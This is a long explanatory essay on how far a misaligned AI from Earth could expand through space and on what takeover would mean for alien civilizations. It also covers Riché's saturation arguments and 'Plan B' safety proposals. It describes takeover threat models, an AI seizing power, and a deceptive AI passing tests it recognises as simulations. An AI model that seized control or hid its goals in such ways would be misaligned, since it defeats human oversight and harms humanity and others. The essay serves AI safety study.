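# Misaligned AI expansion and the fate of potential alien civilizations

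## How far an AI from Earth could spread, and why no one else has been seen

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals differ from what people would want on reflection. The worst case is a takeover, in which such a system gains permanent control of Earth and whatever humanity would have reached in space. Accounts of the harm from a takeover mostly concern humanity, including the people who die or lose power and the descendants who never settle other stars. But an AI that spread through space would also affect any other civilizations there, and any planets where civilizations would one day arise.

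The AI could spread by building self-replicating probes, which would land on an asteroid or planet, copy themselves using the material there and send the copies on. These probes might reach stars where a civilization already exists, planets with only microbes where one would have appeared a billion years later, or empty galaxies that a distant civilization would have settled eventually. How much this adds to the loss from a takeover depends on whether other civilizations exist and how far they will spread. If there are none, the AI takes only what humanity would have had. If others will claim most of the surrounding galaxies whatever happens on Earth, then who controls Earth matters less than it seems.

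### The reachable universe

Some galaxies are so far away that nothing leaving Earth could ever reach them, because the expansion of space is accelerating. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates the limit using a grid that expands with space, which keeps the distances between galaxies at their present values. If a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to today, light crosses c·dt/a(t) of this grid in a short time dt. In the standard cosmological model, a will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light will then cross half as much of the grid in each such period as in the one before, so the total distance it can cross is finite. Light that set out at the Big Bang could cross 62.9 billion light years of the grid over all time. It would have crossed 46.4 billion of them by now, which leaves 16.5 billion for light that sets out today.

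The galaxies within those 16.5 billion light years make up the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the reachable part is about 4.5% of its volume, a figure also given in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Ord estimates that the reachable part contains roughly 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it. Telescopes show these galaxies as they were in the past, but nothing that leaves Earth now will ever reach them.

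A civilization that starts later can reach less, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of range. At 80% of light speed, with stops along the way to regain speed, a civilization that set out 5 billion years ago could reach about 2.7 times the volume now open to Earth. One that sets out 10 billion years from now could reach about 15% of the volume now open to Earth. After roughly 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, the cluster of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Ord calculates that waiting a year would lose about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion, and waiting a million years would lose about 0.02%. An AI could therefore take a long time to prepare and lose little, but a rival with a head start of a few billion years could reach substantially more.

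All of these numbers assume that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, and the case for that assumption has weakened since Ord wrote. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which measures cosmic distances, found evidence at more than three sigma that dark energy changes over time, according to *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025). The final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that dark energy is decaying and, in one specific model, finds a 93.8% preference for a future that may end in the collapse of the universe. That percentage depends on the model being right, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be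 fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility. The expansion also does not appear to be slowing yet. A team led by Phil Wiseman has rebutted a November 2025 claim that it was, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026).

If dark energy is fading, how far an AI could eventually spread depends on how much it fades. Ord's analysis uses w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, which equals −1 if the density is constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the universe's expansion still accelerates, and an AI could reach only a finite number of galaxies. If w is above −1/3, that limit disappears, and in a large enough universe an expanding AI would eventually meet other civilizations in every direction, however rare they are.

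### Probes and their speed

An AI from Earth would have to spread more slowly than light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask how close to light speed it could come, assuming that future technology can copy anything found in nature and that machines can take over any task.

"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes a plan that begins on Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels there powers machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit. The material is made into more solar collectors, which beam power back for more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to process and put in place, this feedback dismantles Mercury in about 31 years and leaves a swarm of collectors around the Sun. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy in range, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined short hops from star to star. Each probe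 coasts for most of its journey, brakes with a rocket, and delivers a 30-gram replicator, which lands on an asteroid and starts building. Two or three generations of probes would cover every reachable star.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider three braking rockets, each matched to a launch speed. The launch times below apply if the swarm's whole output goes into the project.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Launch mass of one probe | Farthest reach, billion light years | Galaxies in range | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
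|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tons | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tons | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

"Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the fusion case. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, at 9 × 10²⁰ joules per probe, requires about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the swarm converts a third of that into usable power and the launchers waste half of the converted power, supplying the energy takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

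These galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies, and partly because they assume coasting probes, which lose speed relative to the galaxies around them as space expands. Ord considers craft that stop and accelerate again, which keeps them at a roughly constant fraction of light speed. The distance they can reach is then proportional to their speed, and the volume to the cube of their speed. Such craft could reach about half of the reachable universe at 80% of light speed, and a thousandth of it, or about 20 million galaxies, at 10%.

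Much of the design is speculative. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw asteroid material. Armstrong and Sandberg base their 30-gram replicator on an analogy with living things (a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak), with a far more conservative 500-ton design from 1980 as a fallback. The heavier replicator raises the launch time from hours to as much as 11,400 years, which would hardly matter to a project that lasts billions of years.

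Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rockets and dust as the most vulnerable. Their fission engine extracts 90% of the theoretical energy of its fuel, while current reactor designs could manage a little over half, and small changes in such figures have very large effects on the probe's mass. Stopping 30 grams from half of light speed takes a fission probe of about 31 tons, while stopping it from 99% would take one heavier than Jupiter. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy the probe, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy to be sure that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. By their formula, ten times as much dust would raise it to hundreds of trillions for the farthest galaxies, and they concede that leaving the Local Group would then become problematic. They also assume that a probe in flight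 has a cross-section of one square centimetre, which would make a 15-ton fusion probe with the density of water 150 kilometres long.

The calculation shows that no known law forbids travel between galaxies at 80% of light speed and that energy is not the obstacle, but it does not show that anyone will make the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that a human society would ever commit itself so completely to one project. An AI in sole control of the solar system would not have to persuade anyone, though it would not necessarily want to expand. If some practical limit does hold probes to a tenth of light speed, it presumably applies to every civilization, so each would have a smaller territory and fewer neighbours.

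### The Fermi observation

If probes from Earth could cross between galaxies, so could probes from elsewhere, and others have had time. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that, of the stars in the Milky Way that could have planets with complex life, three quarters are older than the Sun. Running their equations backwards, they find about 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half of light speed could have arrived by now. With a launch five billion years ago at 99%, the number is 388 million. Yet astronomers see no alien civilization, either here or in the sky. This is the Fermi observation, and the puzzle it raises usually goes by the name of the Fermi paradox. The proposed explanations fall into a handful of families:

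- Civilizations are extremely rare, because life or intelligence almost never gets started.
- Civilizations arise but die out, by their own hand or otherwise, before they spread.
- Travel over such distances is impossible for some reason that nobody has yet identified.
- Every civilization that could spread decides against it.
- Someone reached this region long ago and stays hidden, perhaps while preventing others from expanding (the "zoo" hypothesis is one version).
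- Others are expanding, but neither they nor their light has arrived.

Most of these explanations become less plausible when the search widens from one galaxy to millions. Almost every civilization would have to destroy itself before launching its first probes, though the time between acquiring dangerous technologies and sending out probes might be only a few decades. Alternatively, every faction of every civilization would have to decide to stay home and keep to that decision. Intelligent life could still be rare, but Armstrong and Sandberg point out that it would have to be many orders of magnitude rarer than an empty Milky Way alone would require. They think the hidden incumbent explanation holds up best, since a single early decision, built into the probes, could keep a whole region quiet.

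The last explanation on the list is easy to underrate because a fast expansion gives little warning. Ord shows that a civilization spreading at half the speed of light is already halfway to Earth when its first light arrives, and then appears to approach at the speed of light. As the expansion speed nears that of light, the time between sighting and arrival shrinks towards zero. A civilization could eliminate this warning time by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer arrive before the probes. The Center on Long-Term Risk simulated many possible universes, and in the one that best fits what people on Earth observe, expanding civilizations already control about 22% of the observable universe. Even so, the median wait before any of them becomes visible from Earth is about 1.5 billion years. The lack of sightings is therefore good evidence against old,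 conspicuous civilizations nearby, but much weaker evidence against young or distant ones.

The explanations also differ in what they imply for an AI from Earth. If interstellar distances are impassable, the AI could not reach other civilizations. If a hidden civilization already controls the region, it would probably stop the AI. If civilizations tend to stay on their own planets, the AI might find inhabited worlds with little defence, and if civilizations are rare enough, it would find none.

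### Three effects on others

An expanding AI could destroy a civilization that exists when its probes arrive, but distance narrows the set of likely victims. The Virgo cluster, the nearest galaxy cluster to our own group, is 50 million light years away, so a probe at 80% of light speed would need more than 60 million years to get there. A civilization in Virgo as advanced as humanity is today would have all that time to grow, and Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that even slow ships could settle the disk of a galaxy in 50 million to a billion years. Outright destruction therefore mainly threatens neighbours within the Milky Way, civilizations that never left home, and young ones that arose while the probes were in flight.

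Preemption occurs when an AI occupies a region early and takes apart its planets or captures its starlight, preventing civilizations from evolving there. Preemption also covers worlds that already have microbes or animals, if intelligence would have followed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, expanding civilizations routinely "preclude" later ones in this way. The scope for preemption is very large because probes travelling at a constant fraction of light speed would reach half of all the galaxies open to them within 30 billion years, whereas Ord expects new stars to keep forming for at least a trillion years.

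The AI could also take space that a distant civilization would have reached later. Suppose a civilization 20 billion light years away starts expanding today, and both it and the AI travel at almost the speed of light. Each can go only 16.5 billion light years, so neither can reach the other's home. Along the line between them, however, both could reach everything from 3.5 to 16.5 billion light years from Earth, and they would meet in the middle, at 10 billion. If nothing came from Earth, the other civilization would also get the stretch between 3.5 and 10 billion. If the AI takes that stretch, the civilization would still survive and might flourish, but with less space. Ord puts the outer limit for such competition, among civilizations at our own point in cosmic time, at 33 billion light years, twice the radius of the reachable universe. The region in which civilizations could lose space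 to an AI from Earth therefore has eight times the volume of the region the AI could reach.

Human extinction without a machine successor would have none of these effects. If humans succeeded at aligning AI and then expanded, they could cause all of them, except where they chose to hold back.

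## The view that an expanding AI would take a future from others

If a pandemic or a nuclear war killed everyone on Earth, another civilization could still settle the galaxies that humanity might have settled. It could come from elsewhere, evolve on a planet in one of those galaxies, or perhaps even evolve on Earth. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and then expanded would rule out all of this. It would hold the galaxies itself and have a reason to keep others away, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.

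On this view, AI takeover is worse than extinction, even though humanity loses everything in both. Suppose there is one technological civilization for every 100 galaxies, and each can reach its neighbours' galaxies as well as its own. If a virus wipes out humanity, the neighbours can settle the 100 galaxies that humanity would have had. If a misaligned AI takes over, it uses those galaxies for its own goals, and it may also reach some of the surrounding ones first. The difference matters only to someone who cares about aliens as well as humanity, since many aliens could have lived in those galaxies.

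Riché (2025), in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, assumes that what a misaligned AI does with the universe has negligible value, good or bad. He argues that such an AI leaves the universe no worse than an empty one if there is no one else, but does harm just by taking the space if alien civilizations would have used it, some of them well.

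The argument depends on several assumptions that could be false. Other civilizations must be close enough to use much of the space, the AI must expand and keep what it takes, and the aliens must do something better with the space than the AI would. One reason to expect the aliens to use it better is that evolution probably shaped them, as it shaped humans, and curiosity, play and care for the young may be useful to any social species. This is weak evidence, since evolution also produces cruelty and conquest.

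Another argument for not ruining space for others applies even to people who place no value on most alien lives. Under some decision theories, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what others who reason in the same way will choose. If distant civilizations face the same decision, a civilization that protects space for others has some reason to think that they are doing the same. Some of them would then be protecting space for civilizations whose values humans share. This argument relies on a contested theory and on civilizations nobody can observe, so it will not persuade anyone who does not already accept the theory.

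### An AI that would not expand if alignment failed

If takeover is worse than extinction because the AI spreads, developers could reduce the harm by building AI that would not spread even if it escaped their control. Riché classes this as "Plan B" AI safety, which tries to improve the future assuming alignment has failed.

The general idea is older. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, proposes "fail-safe" measures that would make an uncontrolled AI cause less suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* takes up his suggestion and looks for ways to limit the damage. Forethought's *Project Ideas* includes a related project to work out which kinds of misaligned AI people should prefer, in case one seizes power anyway.

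In the version that concerns aliens, developers would give every advanced system an active preference against settling space. If the system later proved willing to accept correction, they would replace that preference with the goals they wanted an aligned AI to have. Humanity could still expand after solving alignment, and by Ord's figures the delay would put very few galaxies out of reach.

Riché uses a simple model to estimate the benefit of keeping a misaligned AI from expanding. An expansion from Earth scores 1 if the AI is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. If nothing expands from Earth, the score depends on the aliens who get the space instead. He assumes that they would recover 84% of it and produce about 90% as much value per unit of space as the average expansion from Earth, or roughly 75% as much value overall. In his optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds half the time, and half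 of all misaligned AIs never expand. Two thirds of the expansions from Earth are then aligned, so the average expansion scores 2/3 and leaving the space to aliens scores 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5. Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding would therefore achieve half as much as aligning it.

In Riché's pessimistic scenario, alignment succeeds only 1% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 0.015. The score falls because he assumes that alien expansions go wrong nearly as often as expansions from Earth. If alignment is that hard for everyone, a misaligned AI from Earth would mostly take space from other misaligned AIs. He partly offsets this by assuming that a probability near zero is harder to raise than one near a half, so alignment work also achieves less. The value of the proposal still depends heavily on whether aliens are better than humans at controlling their AIs, and nobody has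 evidence about that.

A misaligned AI might also lack the preference against expansion, since it did not acquire the goals its developers intended and this preference would be one of them. The proposal helps only if this preference is easier to instil than the other goals. It probably is to some extent, since "do not settle other stars" is much simpler than everything people would want on reflection. But developers could not test it under realistic conditions, because no AI in training has a real opportunity to leave the solar system. An AI hiding its goals could give the right answers in any simulation it recognized as one. Riché concedes that a misaligned AI may not fully learn or keep the values its developers train into it, especially if it is deceptive.

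Developers who train an AI not to expand would presumably also train it not to seize power. If the AI takes over anyway, its training against seizing power has failed, so its training against expansion has probably failed too. However, an AI might take over Earth because humans stood in the way of its goal, without aiming to expand further.

Giving the AI modest goals would not be enough to stop it from expanding. Gloor describes an AI that cares only about protecting a single paperclip, and another that cares only about its own reward signal. He notes that a clever AI of the second kind might still colonize other galaxies for protection and research. The AI would need an active aversion to expanding. The details of that aversion would matter, because an AI that wanted all of space to stay unsettled would have a reason to visit other civilizations and stop them from spreading, which is the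 harm the developers wanted to avoid. The aversion would also have to last for billions of years in every copy and successor the AI built, since a single lapse could start an expansion.

Gloor's own suggestion is to give the AI a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main goal, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. He acknowledges that making the backup take effect in the right circumstances would be difficult. If developers had checks that reliably detected a bad goal, they could run them before release and withhold any AI that failed. Gloor was writing in 2016 about AIs whose goals programmers specify explicitly. Developers now shape an AI's goals mainly through training, which leaves no obvious place to install a backup.

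The proposal could therefore help where training gets simple preferences right and complicated ones wrong. It offers much less protection against an AI that deceived its developers from the start.

### What each outcome is worth

Even a reliable limit on expansion would be an improvement only if others would do more with the space than the AI would. Earlier research on how common alien civilizations are includes a formula for the value of Earth-originating survival:

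sp(v − qa)

- s is the amount of space that Earth-originating life or machines would reach before anyone else.
- p is the probability that Earth-originating life survives long enough to claim that space.
- v is the value of each unit of space that goes to Earth's descendants.
- q is the displaced share, the fraction of s that others would have occupied if nothing had come from Earth.
- a is the value of each unit of space that goes to an alien civilization.

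This follows from two possibilities. With probability p, Earth's descendants get the space, which is worth sv. With probability 1 − p, they do not, and others occupy a fraction q of it, which is worth sqa. The expected total is psv + (1 − p)sqa, or equivalently sqa + sp(v − qa). In the second form, the first term is what aliens would create if nothing ever came from Earth, and the second is what survival adds.

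In the original formula, v is an average over everything that might expand from Earth, including a misaligned AI. Comparing takeover with extinction requires a separate term for the AI. From here on, v is the value per unit of space if humanity succeeds at alignment, and u, which is not in the original research, is the value per unit of space if a misaligned AI expands.

For the space that Earth would reach first, success is then worth sv, takeover by an expanding AI is worth su, and extinction is worth sqa. An AI that kills humanity but does not expand counts as extinction, because it leaves the same galaxies to others.

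Takeover is worse than extinction only when u is less than qa. The factor q is needed because the AI would use all of the space, while aliens would have used only part of it. If enough galaxies would otherwise have stayed empty, an AI could create less value per galaxy than aliens would and still leave the universe better off than extinction would.

The loss from takeover relative to success is s(v − u), which does not depend on q or a. Other civilizations lose the same galaxies whether an aligned civilization or a misaligned AI takes them, so their loss cancels out. This assumes that both expanders would hold the same space and treat other civilizations the same way.

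Suppose, for example, that s and v both equal 1 and a equals 0.5, so aliens do half as much good with a galaxy as humanity's descendants would. Let q be 0.64, an estimate from a simulation that relies on a disputed way of reasoning from our own existence. Extinction is then worth 0.64 × 0.5, or 0.32.

| | u = 0 | u = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success, sv | 1 | 1 |
| Value of extinction, sqa | 0.32 | 0.32 |
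| Value of takeover, su | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss from extinction, s(v − qa) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Loss from takeover, s(v − u) | 1 | 0.6 |

If the AI's use of space is worthless, takeover is worse than extinction by 0.32, and replacing takeover with success gains about 1.5 times as much as replacing extinction with success. If aliens are also as good as humanity's descendants (a = 1), it gains about 2.8 times as much. But if the AI's use of space has some value (u = 0.4), takeover is better than extinction by 0.08, even though the AI does less good with each galaxy than aliens would.

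The same numbers apply to an AI that stays at home, because a takeover without expansion is equivalent to an extinction in this calculation. Limiting expansion gains 0.32 when u is 0 and loses 0.08 when u is 0.4. Before trying to confine a misaligned AI, developers who thought it might create something worthwhile would have to compare that with what other civilizations would do.

Riché considers an early misaligned AI that destroys humanity but cannot survive on its own or does not care about space. This counts as an extinction in the accounting. If people prevented it but then lost control to a more capable AI that did expand, they would have exchanged sqa for su. He speculates that some safety work, including work on controlling early misaligned systems, could do harm in this way if it lets more civilizations survive to expand under misaligned AI. The exchange is bad only if u is less than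 qa, and the comparison leaves out both the interest people alive today have in preventing the first disaster and the chance that they use the extra time to solve alignment.

The accounting treats value as proportional to space, so the thousandth galaxy is worth as much as the first. Someone who mainly wants at least one flourishing civilization to exist would care much less about a distant civilization losing part of its territory. The accounting also assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the space without a fight. Gloor lists warfare between an uncontrolled AI and other civilizations among the ways such an AI could cause vast suffering. Such warfare would reduce u, possibly below zero, and would also harm others outside s. If alien civilizations mostly create suffering, a is negative, and even an AI whose use of space is worthless is better than extinction.

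### Whether preemption wrongs anyone

The term a does not distinguish between aliens who already exist and aliens who would have existed. Many people would object to this. If probes kill ten billion aliens, there are ten billion victims, but if they dismantle a planet with only microbes, where a civilization would have evolved a billion years later, it is hard to say who the victim is. Philosophers have debated a similar problem about humans, mostly by asking whether it is good to bring happy people into existence.

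According to the total view in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. Apart from the pain and fear of dying, preventing a civilization is then as bad as killing one that would have had the same future. Since few existing civilizations are likely to be in the path of the probes, most of the harm would come from preventing civilizations. But replacing one population with another is not bad in itself on this view, so if the AI filled the same space with more well-being than the aliens would have had, preventing them would make the universe better.

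Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), Jan Narveson is in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Johann Frick defends a similar position in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) by comparing well-being with promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but that is no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, anyone who creates a being has reason to make its life go well, but the prospect of a good life is no reason to create it.

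If this is right, preempted civilizations contribute nothing to a. Only aliens who exist, or who will exist whatever the AI does, count. This includes civilizations that arise while the probes are in flight, because the launch does not affect whether they arise. The accounting may also overstate the loss to a distant civilization that loses half its territory, because most of the aliens who would have lived there will never exist.

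The same reasoning applies to humanity's descendants in space, who are also merely possible people. If they are not counted, v shrinks too, and most of the remaining loss from takeover is harm to people already alive. Someone who gives full weight to unborn humans and none to unborn aliens needs some other justification, such as a special tie to their own species or a belief that human lives would be better.

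Person-affecting views also have trouble with cases where an action changes who will exist. Suppose the AI captures most of a star's light and leaves one planet dim and cold. A civilization still evolves there, but its members' lives are barely worth living. If the AI had stayed away, evolution would have taken a different course and other individuals would have lived there in comfort. The AI seems to have done something bad, yet it has made nobody worse off, since the civilization's members would not otherwise have existed. Derek Parfit calls this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concludes that the badness of such outcomes cannot depend only on effects on particular people.

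Parfit did not accept the total view either. It implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives, which he calls the repugnant conclusion. This matters for u because a misaligned AI might run vast numbers of minds that are only slightly content. On the total view, those minds could be worth more than the flourishing civilizations the AI displaced.

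John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), raises a logical problem for neutrality about new lives. Suppose the emergence of an alien civilization makes the universe neither better nor worse. A universe without the civilization is then exactly as good as one where it lives modestly or one where it lives splendidly. But the splendid universe is better than the modest one, so they cannot both be equal to the universe without the civilization. A defender of neutrality can reply that the universes with and without the civilization are not precisely comparable. Broome rejects this form of neutrality because it would allow the addition of new lives to cancel out real harms.

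Many people also believe that it is wrong to create miserable lives but that there is no duty to create happy ones, a combination philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. For someone who accepts it, preemption could be a benefit, because it prevents whatever suffering the aliens would have had, and their lost happiness does not count against it. Any suffering the AI itself caused would still matter. Gloor thinks an uncontrolled AI might create suffering minds on a very large scale as a by-product of its work, in the programs that design its technology or in simulations of evolution.

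Views based on rights also distinguish between killing and preemption. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), Joel Feinberg argues that future people have rights we should respect now, but only because they will exist, and that no one has a right to be brought into existence. He says that if humanity chose to stop having children, it would be a tragedy but would violate no one's rights. On this account, an AI that prevented a civilization from ever evolving would not violate the rights of its potential members. But an AI that dismantled a planet with complex animals could wrong those animals, even if no civilization would ever have evolved there, because Feinberg holds that beings with interests can have rights.

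Civilizations that already exist have a clear right not to be killed, but their claim to galaxies they have not reached is weaker. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) allows people to take unowned land by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. An expander that claimed every galaxy it could reach would violate this condition if others were going to need some of them. This applies equally to a misaligned AI and an aligned civilization.

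The claim that takeover is far worse than extinction therefore depends mainly on the total view or something close to it. On person-affecting and rights-based views, killing existing aliens is wrong, but preemption would probably affect far more aliens than killing. Someone unsure could give alien lives partial weight. Halving a in the example lowers qa from 0.32 to 0.16, so an AI with a u of 0.2 would be worse than extinction at full weight but slightly better at half weight.

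### Preemption by an aligned civilization

An aligned civilization that spread as fast as it could would also preempt others, so if preemption is a reason to fear a misaligned AI, it seems to be a reason to fear human success too.

One reply is that an aligned civilization could choose to limit its expansion. It could leave planets with life alone, or keep whole galaxies empty for civilizations that have not yet arrived or evolved. It could also let others settle among its own people. A misaligned AI might do some of this too, but it might lack the motive that people who cared about aliens would have.

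If Earth's descendants set aside a fraction k of s, made up of space that others would eventually occupy, success is worth s[(1 − k)v + ka] instead of sv. The loss from takeover becomes s[(1 − k)v + ka − u]. With v = 1, a = 0.5, u = 0 and a tenth of the space in reserve, the value of success and the loss from takeover both fall from s to 0.95s.

This result is awkward for the reply. The reserves make success slightly less valuable, because aliens do less good with the space than humanity's descendants would. On the total view, reserves add value only if a is greater than v. A civilization that wanted to maximize total value and was confident that a was lower would leave none. The case for reserves therefore needs another basis, such as the rights of those who already exist, Locke's condition, or doubt about whether humans can judge the worth of alien lives fairly. Diminishing returns could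 also support it, since a new civilization might gain more from its first galaxy than an enormous one would from its billionth.

If the civilization left one star in every thousand alone as a reserve, choosing stars with living planets, it would give up at most 0.1% of sv. Any civilizations that evolved there could exist and flourish at home, but they would still lose nearly all of the space they might have settled. A small reserve therefore does much more to protect their right to exist than to preserve the total that the accounting measures.

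If Earth's descendants share their territory with aliens, any value the aliens create there counts toward v, and trade and cooperation could increase v further. This makes the loss from takeover, s(v − u), larger, but only if the AI would not have shared in the same way.

Holding back would also require enforcement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* lists setting aside resources for impartial moral purposes among the public goods that settlers might want on a galactic scale. This would be hard to provide without an authority governing all the settlements, since each could leave the others to contribute, and news of a cheat could take millions of years to spread. The paper proposes putting a superintelligent monitor on every probe to enforce common rules. An aligned civilization that wanted to protect reserves would probably have to install these monitors before the first launch,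 because a faction that broke the rules and left at nearly the speed of light would be very hard to catch.

Killing is different, because an aligned civilization would presumably spare the inhabited worlds it reached. If a misaligned AI destroyed them, the loss from takeover would be greater than s(v − u) if u counted only what the AI did with its territory. That difference would matter on the total, person-affecting and rights-based views.

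## The view that others would claim the resources anyway

If nothing ever expands from Earth, other civilizations may settle most of the galaxies humanity would have settled. Human extinction would then change who uses those galaxies, and when, but few would stay empty. On this view, preventing extinction matters less for the distant future than it first appears, and making sure an expansion from Earth goes well matters more.

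### Origins of the argument

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, made an early version of the argument in 2015. He thinks settling space would probably increase total suffering. If no one else would settle this part of the universe, humans would turn dead matter into minds, some of which would suffer terribly. But if aliens would settle it anyway, much of that suffering would happen with or without humans. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) quotes his conclusion that whether humans should colonize space then "becomes less obvious". The answer depends partly on whether humans would be more compassionate than the aliens.

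Tomasik also noticed that the replacements need not exist yet. Suppose that new stars keep forming for 10 trillion years and that intelligent life first became possible about 10 billion years ago. If expanding civilizations arise in this region about once every 10 trillion years, the chance of humanity appearing this early was about one in a thousand. If they arise about once every 10 billion years, humanity's timing is unsurprising, and others will almost certainly follow. Anyone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 99.9% sure of the higher one.

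Tomasik distrusted such a strong result and put the probability that others would eventually take humanity's place at no more than about 70%. He cited an estimate that about 90% of the stars that will ever exist have already formed, which would mean humanity did not appear especially early. Cosmic expansion also leaves later civilizations with smaller territories, so a few of them might fill only a small part of the space.

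*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) uses a simulation to estimate how much of the reachable universe others would claim. On one disputed way of reasoning from our own existence, others would already hold about 95% of it by the time anything from Earth arrived, and would eventually reach around 70% of the rest (Riché uses 64%). Finnveden concludes that people who welcome expansion by others have some reason to prefer improving the future over reducing extinction risks that do not involve AI. The opposite holds for people who think such expansion is bad.

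Riché collects passages in which others later reached similar conclusions. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that if intelligent life turned out to be common, people concerned with the long term should put less effort into protecting humanity and take more risks for a better future. In 2023 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested it would be reasonable to assign a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve if humans died out, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the solar systems humanity would have settled. If the two are independent, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is 1%.

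### Riché's two hypotheses

Riché's series turns these remarks into two hypotheses. He calls an expanding civilization a space-faring civilization, or SFC.

- The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that such civilizations will claim most resources "regardless of whether humanity creates an SFC".
- The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that "Humanity's Space-Faring Civilization would produce utility similar to other SFCs".

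Utility here means the expected value of each unit of resources a civilization takes, averaged over all the ways its expansion could turn out, including expansion by a misaligned AI.

The first hypothesis is about what to assume when making a decision, which differs slightly from a prediction. Riché finds it mostly false for someone who counts only what their own choice causes, but mostly true for someone who also counts the matching choices of exact copies of themselves on distant planets. His estimate that others would recover 84% of the space assumes that the copies' choices count.

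If both hypotheses hold, whether humanity expands matters much less than how good its expansion is. Riché calls this the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis and notes that it somewhat contradicts Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument that failing to settle space would prevent an enormous number of worthwhile lives.

### Measuring saturation

To test the first hypothesis, Riché takes the space that humanity would occupy and asks what share of it would stay empty if humanity never expanded. He calls this share humanity's marginal saturation. The name is confusing because the share is low when the universe is full. In the accounting of takeover and extinction, it is 1 − q, where q is the displaced share.

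Suppose a region contains 100 galaxies. If humanity is alone there, it takes all 100, and all of them stay empty if it dies out, so its marginal saturation is 100%. If there is a second civilization on the far side, each takes 50. Should humanity die out, the other civilization can reach 30 of humanity's 50 before cosmic expansion carries the rest out of range. Twenty stay empty, so humanity's marginal saturation is 40%. With a third civilization, humanity's territory might shrink to 34 galaxies, of which its two neighbours could reach 32. The remaining 2 would stay empty, for a marginal saturation of about 6%.

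The share can also be high in a region that is nearly full. If humanity arrived last and took only the 2 galaxies that its neighbours could never reach, its marginal saturation would be 100%, even though others held the remaining 98. Marginal saturation therefore depends on when and where humanity appeared, as well as on how many civilizations there are.

In Riché's simple model, civilizations appear at random places, all at the same moment, and spread at the speed of light. Let D be the average number of civilizations in a volume the size of the reachable universe. The probability that none of them can reach a given galaxy is e⁻ᴰ. This is also the marginal saturation, since adding one more civilization affects only galaxies that no other civilization can reach.

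| Civilizations per reachable universe (D) | Galaxies none can reach (marginal saturation) | Galaxies exactly one can reach | Galaxies two or more can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.33 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The marginal saturation falls from 72% to 5% as the density rises ninefold, from D = 0.33 to D = 3. Nobody knows the true density to anywhere near a factor of nine. Someone whose guesses range over many powers of ten should therefore expect the universe to be either almost empty or almost full. Riché acknowledges that the model's assumptions are false. Real civilizations would appear at different times, and the earlier ones would reach more.

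### What Riché concludes

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 20, a war or pandemic ends intelligent life on Earth. In 40, an aligned civilization expands, and in 40, a misaligned AI does. An aligned expansion scores 1 and a misaligned one scores 0. If both hypotheses hold completely, aliens take all of the space in the 20 extinction futures and do as well with it as the average expansion from Earth, which scores 0.5. The total is 40 + 10, or 50.

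Suppose better defences prevent 10 of the extinctions, and those 10 futures split evenly between aligned and misaligned expansion. There are now 45 aligned expansions, 45 misaligned ones and 10 extinctions, and the total is still 50. Aligning five of the misaligned AIs instead would also give 45 aligned expansions, but would raise the total to 55.

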